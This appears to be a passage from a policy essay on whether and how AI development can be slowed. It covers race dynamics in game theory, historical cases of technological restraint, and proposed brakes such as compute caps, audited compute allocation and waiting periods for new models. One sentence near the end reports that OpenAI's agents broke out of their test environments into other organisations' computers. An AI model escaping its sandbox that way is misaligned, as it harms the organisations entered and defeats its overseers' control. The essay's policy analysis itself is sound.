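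Even the image of the stream allows for this. *Water Above the Ocean* points out that a great deal of water never reaches the lowest point, and some ice has stayed frozen in place for over a million years. How an outcome comes about can also matter as much as the outcome itself. Britain was probably bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with violence that killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced millions.

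### Disinclination and prevention

In his 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion, David Chalmers argued that, absent defeaters, people will create human-level AI within centuries, more capable AI will follow within decades, and AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice will come soon after. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentioned disasters, disinclination (those who could build the machines do not want to) and active prevention (someone stops those who want to).

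Competition weakens disinclination but can strengthen active prevention. Disinclination is fragile because everyone able to build the machine has to share it. If twenty developers could each build it, and each independently had a 90% chance of being unwilling, the chance that all twenty would abstain is only 12%. The advantage of being first would tempt them further. Active prevention requires only that those who want it have enough power, and rivalry can strengthen their motive. A state that fears a rival's AI has a reason to stop the rival, though it may not want to stop its own development.

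Chalmers's definition includes artificial systems, so a capable machine could also be disinclined. It might refuse to build a more intelligent successor if, like its human makers, it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. People could hardly rely on this, since by then the machine would be making the decision.

### Competition as the source of the danger

For Vinge and Dafoe, competition explains why people can't avoid a dangerous technology. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo thinks that competition could itself make the technology dangerous. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, supposes that engineers have learned to make superintelligent machines pursue exactly the goals they are given, and that governments leave markets alone. He then asks which firms would prosper. Firms pay for growth largely out of the earnings they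 keep, which for the whole economy are

$$RE = F - wL - (i+\delta)K - g$$

Here $F$ is the value of what firms produce, $w$ is the wage for each unit of labour $L$, and $g$ is net taxes. For each unit of capital $K$, which includes machines, firms pay households $i$ in dividends and interest and lose $\delta$ to wear. A firm that pays less to workers, owners or governments keeps more and can grow faster. Suppose two firms start at the same size and both earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays out half its earnings and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After fifty years the second firm is about ten times as large as the first.

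Pueyo expects firms run by machines to push wages down to subsistence, or to zero if human labour is no longer useful. Owners would fare no better, because firms that paid them dividends would lose ground to firms with no human owners. Firms would produce mainly for one another, and the economy would grow without benefiting anyone. This post-singularity regime could arise without anyone intending it or any machine disobeying its instructions.

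The scenario is deliberately extreme. Real firms often raise money by promising to pay investors back, and governments tax and regulate them, so selection does not act on retained earnings alone. Pueyo thinks such protections would be unstable, because people living off firms that no longer needed them would be like parasites on a much cleverer host. He finds some hope in the conclusion that even the rich would lose, because it gives them a reason to support change.

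Pueyo wants degrowth, a planned move to an economy that uses fewer resources and rewards cooperation over expansion. One method would be to publish a scorecard of each firm's social and environmental record, so that buyers and governments could favour the better firms and help them grow. He thinks this could also slow technical change to a more manageable pace by easing the pressure to innovate. But a country that relaxed competition at home would still face rivals abroad, and Dafoe's mechanism would apply to it. Pueyo therefore also wants countries to bring the global market under democratic control, before machines make the shift of power to markets irreversible. That would require the cooperation between rivals that Vinge thought impossible.

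### A race between two players

A simple game shows when such cooperation could hold. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers are illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 5.5. Any race, by one player or both, has a probability $p$ of ending in a disaster worth −20 to each.

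A lone racer gets 10 with probability $1-p$ and −20 with probability $p$, so its expected payoff is $10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $6$ | $1 - 21p$ |
| Race | $10 - 30p$ | $5.5 - 25.5p$ |

When $p$ is 0, racing is always the better choice. A player who races gets 10 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5.5 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5.5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge described.

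A risk of disaster can make restraint the better choice for a player whose rival is holding back. Such a player gains by racing only if $10 - 30p$ is more than 6, so once $p$ exceeds 4/30, or about 0.13, neither player gains by being the first to race, and mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a player whose rival is racing does better by racing too whenever $5.5 - 25.5p$ is more than $1 - 21p$, which is true for every $p$ below 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to do what the other does.

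The choice then depends on how confident each player is about the other.

| Risk of disaster, $p$ | Racing alone | Both racing | Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | no confidence is enough |
| 0.10 | 7 | 3.0 | no confidence is enough |
| 0.15 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 88% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 1 | −2.2 | 39% |

Danger alone does not produce restraint. At a risk of 10%, both players still race, and each expects about half of what they would get if both held back. Just above the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible, each player will hold back only if almost certain that the other will too.

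The players also need to agree about the risk. Suppose one believes that $p$ is 0.3 and the other believes that it is 0.05. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does, expecting 8.5 from racing alone. The pessimist knows this and races too, expecting −2.2 from joining in and −5.3 from staying out, so the optimist in effect decides for both. Even two pessimists may race if each mistakenly thinks the other is an optimist. Serious AI forecasters disagree so widely that this problem is probably a bigger obstacle to restraint than greed.

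Inspection can provide some of the missing assurance. Suppose a player who secretly starts to race has some chance of being seen early enough for the other to catch up, so that both end up racing. If the risk of disaster is 10%, a 25% chance of early detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. With no risk of disaster, the chance of detection would have to be 89%. Reducing the prize also works. If an agreement to share the winnings, or a government tax on them, cut the payoff from racing alone to less than 6, holding back together would be stable even at $p = 0$.

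In the game as described, a second racer adds no danger. People assume the same when they justify joining a race by saying that someone else will build the machine anyway. Suppose instead that one racer brings a 20% risk of disaster and two bring 40%, because each cuts corners to stay ahead. A player can then expect −4.7 from joining and −3.2 from staying out, so holding back is the better choice even for a player who is certain that the other will race.

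## What past restraint of technologies shows

A two-player game shows when restraint could last, but only history can show whether people have ever given up a technology they wanted.

The definition of restraint supplies a test for a real precedent, with three conditions:

1. The technology was feasible, or people could have made it so with an effort they could afford.
2. It promised an advantage to whoever had it.
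3. People who could have had it chose not to.

It also matters how long the restraint held, who enforced it and how breaches came to light. If nobody can check whether people are obeying a ban, it may look successful only because violators keep quiet.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This excludes a company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits. The test suits a study of conscience, but self-interested restraint also counts as steering, for example when a developer stops because the machine might kill its own staff.

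### Why people overlook restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people have held back promising technologies more often than most of us think. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust". Other cases are delays that nobody intended. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

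Maas thinks people miss cases of restraint partly because technologies that nobody built leave little trace. A new weapon appears in parades and history books, while the plans for a rejected one sit in an archive, if anyone kept them. Suppose people built 60 of 100 attractive technologies and refused 40, and historians wrote about 90% of those built but only 10% of those refused. A reader would find 54 built and 4 refused, and would conclude that people refuse about 7% of attractive technologies, when the true figure is 40%.

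In hindsight, people also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, and that its backers would have raced ahead if they had seen a chance. Maas finds that this is sometimes right, but that other projects ended because of political infighting, and a few because decision-makers were worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

The record can also make restraint look more deliberate than it was. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnamese supply routes in 1972, after journalists had exposed the operation. Governments did not sign the treaty against such methods until 1977, so it can't have ended that programme, though it may have stopped anyone from starting again. The record also can't include any failure of restraint that ended civilisation,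 because nobody would be left to write about it.

Another approach is to estimate how long inventions take to appear once they become possible. The writer Brian Potter used AI to do this for well over a hundred inventions and found that the gap was usually not very large, according to an extract in (Roughly) Daily. This is evidence that people seldom leave a good idea unused for long. But the list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out any technology that people have refused to this day.

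### Valuable technologies that people slowed

Katja Grace (2022) observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people pursue hardly any of the technologies open to them, because most are worthless. Grace puts AI that would probably destroy its makers in the same category, since nobody who understood this would have a reason to build it. People might still build it, either by mistake or because they care more about short-term success.

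She then lists technologies that do seem valuable but whose progress has been greatly slowed by worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, even though the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year.

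Grace also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay wasn't restraint, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough benefit quickly leads to an invention.

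Grace's list consists of guesses, as she says. Jeffrey Heninger, her colleague at AI Impacts, later examined three cases closely, and the organisation's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* sets out the lessons. One case was the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards caution. Another case was nuclear power, where American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. With fewer plants to build, engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply, so limits on use also held back development.

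AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is that it isn't clear who could have collected the benefits. A vaccine company that delivers a month early does not earn the value of the lives this saves, and nobody gets paid for cooling the planet. Society lost a great deal in these cases, but the people making the decisions may not have been very tempted to go ahead. Companies developing AI are strongly tempted because they can sell what they make.

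### A choice, or just poor technology?

One of Maas's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a technology was restrained or was just a bad product. In the 1900s electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and who dreamed of touring.

The obvious objection is that electric cars had bad batteries. Petrol held several hundred times as much energy per kilogram as the lead batteries of the day. Engines wasted most of that energy, but a petrol car could still go much further and be refilled in minutes, so people who wanted to tour had a practical reason to buy one. Batteries good enough for long journeys at a reasonable price arrived about a century later, with lithium.

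Choice and technology affect each other. If more people had bought electric cars, manufacturers would have spent more on batteries, much as building more nuclear plants would have made them cheaper. But higher sales alone probably would not have brought the lithium battery forward by many decades. Even if Maas is right about masculinity, the example fails the test because the buyers took the car they preferred and nobody gave up an advantage.

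If three-quarters of the 160 candidate cases failed in the same way, 40 would remain. That would be enough to refute the claim that people never refuse a useful technology, though a technological determinist could answer that most of the 40 were only delays. The least doubtful cases are those where someone gave up a technology that already worked. South Africa, for instance, built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990.

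### Six cases

The table applies the test to six well-known attempts at restraint.

| Case | Does it pass the test? | How long has it held? | Who enforces it? | How did breaches come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No: nobody who could have the bomb gave it up | It never began | Nobody | There was no agreement to break |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes for the United States, no for the Soviet Union | Since 1975, with one enormous breach | Each state polices itself | A scientist defected in 1989 |
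| Asilomar pause, 1974 | Yes | About seven months, followed by safety rules | Scientists, then the agency that funded them | No known breach of the pause |
| Heritable gene editing, after 2018 | Mostly: the benefit is still uncertain | Eight years | National laws and courts | A journalist found the trial, and the scientist announced it |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Yes, with the help of substitutes | Almost four decades | Governments, through trade rules and payments | Scientists measured the gas in the air |
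| Mirror life, 2024 | Not yet: nobody can make it | Two years | Scientists and those who fund them | No known breach |

**The Baruch Plan.** In early 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. An American committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own the materials and plants needed to make them. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June and added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons first and work out how to verify compliance later.

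The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which of them should make concessions first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to accept outside control of its atomic work while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check on other countries. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

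Stalin began a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet archives described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin nevertheless approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after the Americans criticised the Soviet position for lacking one. A government's public support for control is therefore poor evidence that it would accept control in practice. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the plan had proposed, followed in 1957.

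In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They find it more hopeful that a scheme that would normally have sounded naive became the official policy of the United States, which had a nuclear monopoly, and won support even from people who thought mainly in terms of national power. But that support was shallow, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan.

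The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. It gave up weapons that worked, although its nuclear arsenal made the choice easier. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from Britain's draft.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Soviet officials blamed contaminated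 meat, and that President Boris Yeltsin admitted only much later that the cause was an accident at a military laboratory.

Insiders provided the proof that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and a second senior insider later confirmed and extended his account. The University of Kent's *Biopreparat* names them as Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatian Alibekov. A list of successful restraint compiled in 1985 could therefore have wrongly included the Soviet Union. After the defection, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government on as many as fifteen occasions, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia's three main military laboratories were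 still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

Leitenberg also describes how, after the United States had given up its weapons, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the American programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced Soviet decisions, but a country that wants its rivals to believe in its restraint should not give them false reports that it is cheating.

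The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the next talks on strengthening it for 7 to 11 December 2026. Even so, biological weapons have not become widespread, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) attributes this in major part to the treaty. Another reason may be that the weapons are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that uses them.

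**The Asilomar pause.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

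About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. Biological safeguards included using bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The institutes funded most of the research and could withdraw the money from anyone who disobeyed. Even so, in 1977 a team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only when the journal *Science* reported it.

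The fears proved exaggerated, and the institutes relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says the process succeeded because scientists raised the alarm themselves, before entrenched opposition could form. He doubts that the same approach would work for later disputes, in which more people had money at stake or held irreconcilable moral views. This contrast is somewhat overstated. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out that commercial hopes surrounded gene cloning from the start, although in 1974 nobody had yet built an industry that a pause would have shut down.

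**Heritable gene editing.** In November 2018 a journalist found records of a Chinese trial to edit the genes of human embryos, and the scientist running it, He Jiankui, announced that twin girls had already been born. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody else has publicly claimed to have produced a gene-edited baby since. Grace finds it striking that countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks gene editing could make them more competitive.

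The temptation to edit human embryos has been modest so far, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and any national advantage from editing would take a generation to appear. Restraint is now weakening as the technique improves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports new research in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that by September was trying to prove that the benefits of editing out diseases outweigh the risks.

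**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since ended about 99% of production of the chemicals it covers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. But they easily pass the test, because a profitable industry already existed and its owners closed it.

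The Montreal Protocol made staying outside expensive by barring members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes it could expect to sell. Scientists could detect violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

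**Mirror life.** Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for them. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. So far they have given up only a research programme, and the restraint will not be tested until someone is able to make a mirror bacterium.

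### Delay or lasting restraint

Of the six cases, only the ozone agreement clearly shows lasting restraint by nearly everyone involved. The United States has kept to the ban on biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, so have most other countries, but the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, broke it. Asilomar was intended as a delay. The restraint on gene editing increasingly looks like a delay too, because much of the case against the technique rests on safety, and that objection weakens as the technique becomes more accurate. The Baruch Plan produced neither lasting restraint nor a delay, since the Soviet Union built its bomb as fast as it could.

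Someone steering AI may want only a delay. The biologists at Asilomar gained seven months and used them to work out which precautions different experiments needed. Their pause was short enough that nobody lost much by waiting, and everyone could see what would end it.

### How AI compares

The successful cases shared several features, some of which advanced AI has only in part. One is a small number of suppliers. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one agency paid for most American work on recombinant DNA. Similarly, only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable AI models. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is easier to enter than nuclear technology was, and that private companies now lead the work where governments once did. Having few suppliers also doesn't help if they are determined rivals. In 1946 only one country had nuclear weapons, and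 the determination of one other country to build them was enough to defeat the plan.

Limits on AI would be harder to monitor than a ban on a gas, which drifts to monitoring stations wherever the factory is. The Soviet biological weapons laboratories looked like civilian ones from outside, and data centres present a similar problem. Large ones are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what their owners are doing in them. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model might look much like one updating a search engine, so checking compliance with an AI treaty would require more than photographs of buildings.

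Giving up several past technologies took little sacrifice because substitutes existed. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other gases, the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and prospective parents can have embryos tested instead of edited. Chemists can make potentially useful mirror-image drugs without mirror bacteria. Narrower AI tools could replace more general ones for many purposes, but a company that wants AI able to do its research has no comparable substitute. The more capable AI becomes, the more a company would give up by accepting a narrower tool.

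The successes also depended on shared fear. People in every country were at risk of skin cancer from ultraviolet light, and the biologists of 1974 worried about infecting themselves. People had also seen what a nuclear bomb did to a city, but even the fear of another was not enough. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the risk of AI accidents to be harder to grasp, because it is subtler and depends more on theory. If developers believed that an uncontrolled machine would kill them too, Grace's argument would apply and they would need little persuading to stop. They currently disagree widely about how likely that is.

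Maas adds some features that helped countries and companies give up a technology without any agreement: a long, uncertain route to it with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in control of the work, or public dislike. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. The lack of a long, unprofitable route may matter most. Nobody could sell a partly developed nuclear-powered aircraft, but AI companies sell each model and use the money to build the next. It is also too late to copy Asilomar exactly, because AI already has an industry, which Berg's colleagues could only imagine for their own field.

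The size of the advantage a technology offers probably explains as much as all of these factors. Restraint worked best for refrigerants, where the advantage was small, and failed for the atomic bomb, where it was large. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, so later arms-control agreements had a natural level at which to set limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

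The successful cases of restraint could also tolerate some violations. He Jiankui's experiment did not lead to a wave of others, a few years of illegal CFC production did only modest damage to the ozone layer, and the Soviet biological weapons programme caused no epidemic beyond its own accident. Suppose twenty organisations could build a dangerous technology, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. They would average two breaches a decade, which would be an excellent record for refrigerants. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might put the whole world at risk, in which case a policy as successful as the control of nuclear power would still not be good enough. For a 90% chance of no breach in ten years, each organisation's yearly risk would have to be about 0.05% instead of 1%.

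## Choosing what to hold back, and how much time it buys

A government or company that wants to slow AI can only do so by limiting the inputs to progress, and developers can often make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. A limit that looks strong may therefore delay progress very little. Most published estimates of these delays come from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and his colleagues' forecasting group. They expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody intervenes, so they are estimating delays to an event they think is close.

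### What goes into AI progress

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) name the inputs that a brake could act on. Training compute goes into the long runs that produce a new model, and experiment compute into the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas. People supply the ideas and write the code, and AI systems increasingly do this work too, as automated labour. A brake has to reduce one of these inputs or require a safeguard that makes developers use them less efficiently, such as a ban on neuralese, in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read instead of in words.

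In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how labour and compute combine:

$$s \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $s$ is the speed of software progress, meaning progress that doesn't come from larger training runs. $L$ is research labour, human and automated, and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. If a regulator cuts $C$ to a quarter and nothing else changes, progress slows to about 54% of its original speed. To restore that speed, a company would need 3.1 times as much labour. It couldn't treble its human researchers in a few months, but it could run more copies of a model, and Anthropic's staff already think AI speeds up their work about twelvefold.

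The formula probably makes the substitution look too easy. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI researchers also need chips to run. A limit on all the compute that a company spends on improving its models therefore restricts training, experiments and automated labour, while a limit on training runs leaves the other two unrestricted.

Labour and compute also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose AI produces more ideas will buy more compute to test them, and that AI's own share falls below half once this compute is counted separately. This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and Davidson read the same report as showing that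 the pace had doubled without a matching increase in compute. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the report, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Tadepalli is right, restricting research compute would be a better way to slow AI development than it had seemed.

### A ceiling on training compute

The simplest way to slow AI development is a fixed limit on the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. An inspector can check the plan for a training run before it starts, without having to judge what the model will be able to do. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on both training and running AI, backed by security features in the chips like those in a modern phone. Without a cap on running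 models, a company could train one permitted model and use a million copies of it to do research.

A fixed compute cap weakens over time because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with a smaller training run. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some starting date. If algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, a fixed cap allows about 6 times the effective compute after one year and about 36 times after two. A developer who needed 36 times the permitted compute to build a model in 2027 could then build it legally in 2029.

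The sixfold figure is uncertain, and a small experiment gives a much lower one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score twelvefold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow only about 3.5 times the effective compute after two years. The frontier figure is probably higher, because their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers use, and they left out later stages of training and anything the companies keep secret.

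Even if algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute sixfold a year, a cap on training compute would still gain some time. If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, effective compute would have grown 24-fold a year, reaching 576 times its starting level after two years. Under the cap, it would take about three and a half years to get there. This assumes that the cap doesn't change the speed of algorithmic progress. It might slow that progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs, or speed it up, because efficiency would become the main way to compete.

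A regulator could keep effective compute constant by cutting the cap to a sixth of its value every year. A cap that began at $10^{26}$ operations would be below $3 \times 10^{24}$ two years later, and would soon apply to universities and small firms, which are much harder to inspect than five or six giant companies.

A training limit would have failed if models trained within it could do what it was meant to prevent. Regulators would therefore need to test models trained within the limit as well as those that exceed it.

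### Holding back research compute

Larsen and Dean would limit the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. The limit covers running experiments, preparing data, training better models, and any AI labour that helps with these. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to about 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Companies might accept this more readily than a halt because they could sell far more access to their existing models.

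Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, which slows progress to about 52% of full speed in Greenblatt's formula. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies nearly the same slowdown. If developers needed one year to automate AI research at full speed, they would need about two years at half speed, a delay of about a year. The same cap would cause a longer delay if the explosion were further away.

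A percentage cap also allows more compute as companies grow. If a company tripled its chips every year, 15% of its compute would equal 64% of its original compute after about sixteen months. A fixed limit in chip-hours, or a percentage that fell each year, would restrict companies for longer.

Nobody outside a company can see how it uses its chips, so the cap depends on an audit. Larsen and Dean call theirs verified compute allocation disclosure, and it has four steps:

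1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the model and the data.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, using AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
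4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every other brake needs this audit. Without it, a company could break any rule by using chips that inspectors can't see. It could also rent compute elsewhere, or describe capabilities research as safety research, and the line between the two is often unclear. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method would fail against companies trying hard to evade a cap. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

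*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid most arguments about what counts as safety research. Companies would spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on research whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. A company gains little advantage over competitors from research it has to publish, so it would have less reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work. But foreign rivals could also read anything useful.

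Auditors could catch some cheating by comparing the chips a company has bought with those in its logs. They should also test its models. If scores kept rising at the old rate after research compute had fallen by three-quarters, either the company was hiding compute or labour had replaced it. Either way, the regulator would need to tighten the cap. Lifland and colleagues would adjust their minimum shares in this way, based on measured capability.

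Slower research may delay developers less than they fear. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. A company that avoided such accidents by working more slowly might not end up far behind one that went as fast as it could.

### Making each model wait

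Another way to slow growth is to restrict automated labour rather than compute. Under a waiting period, a developer may train a new model and perhaps sell it, but may not use it to help build the next one until some time has passed. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has agreed to try 14. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies be allowed to use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

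A waiting period has an unusual effect on the growth equation. If $\tau$ is the length of the wait, growth today depends on the AI of $\tau$ ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t-\tau)^{\beta}$$

For the next $\tau$ days, models that already exist determine the growth rate, so $x$ can't become infinite within that time. The same is true of the $\tau$ days after that, and so on. If everyone always obeyed the wait, it would therefore prevent a finite-time singularity, however strong the feedback. Growth could still be faster than exponential and take AI past any level that people consider dangerous. The equation also assumes that all the feedback passes through models that have completed the wait.

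The dangerous levels may come too soon for a short wait to matter much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. In both cases, the delay is roughly one waiting period for the first milestone and two for the second.

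The effect is small because a slightly older model is still very useful. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 75 days behind the newest can handle tasks about three-fifths as long. Being nine months behind is a much more serious handicap, since the model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long.

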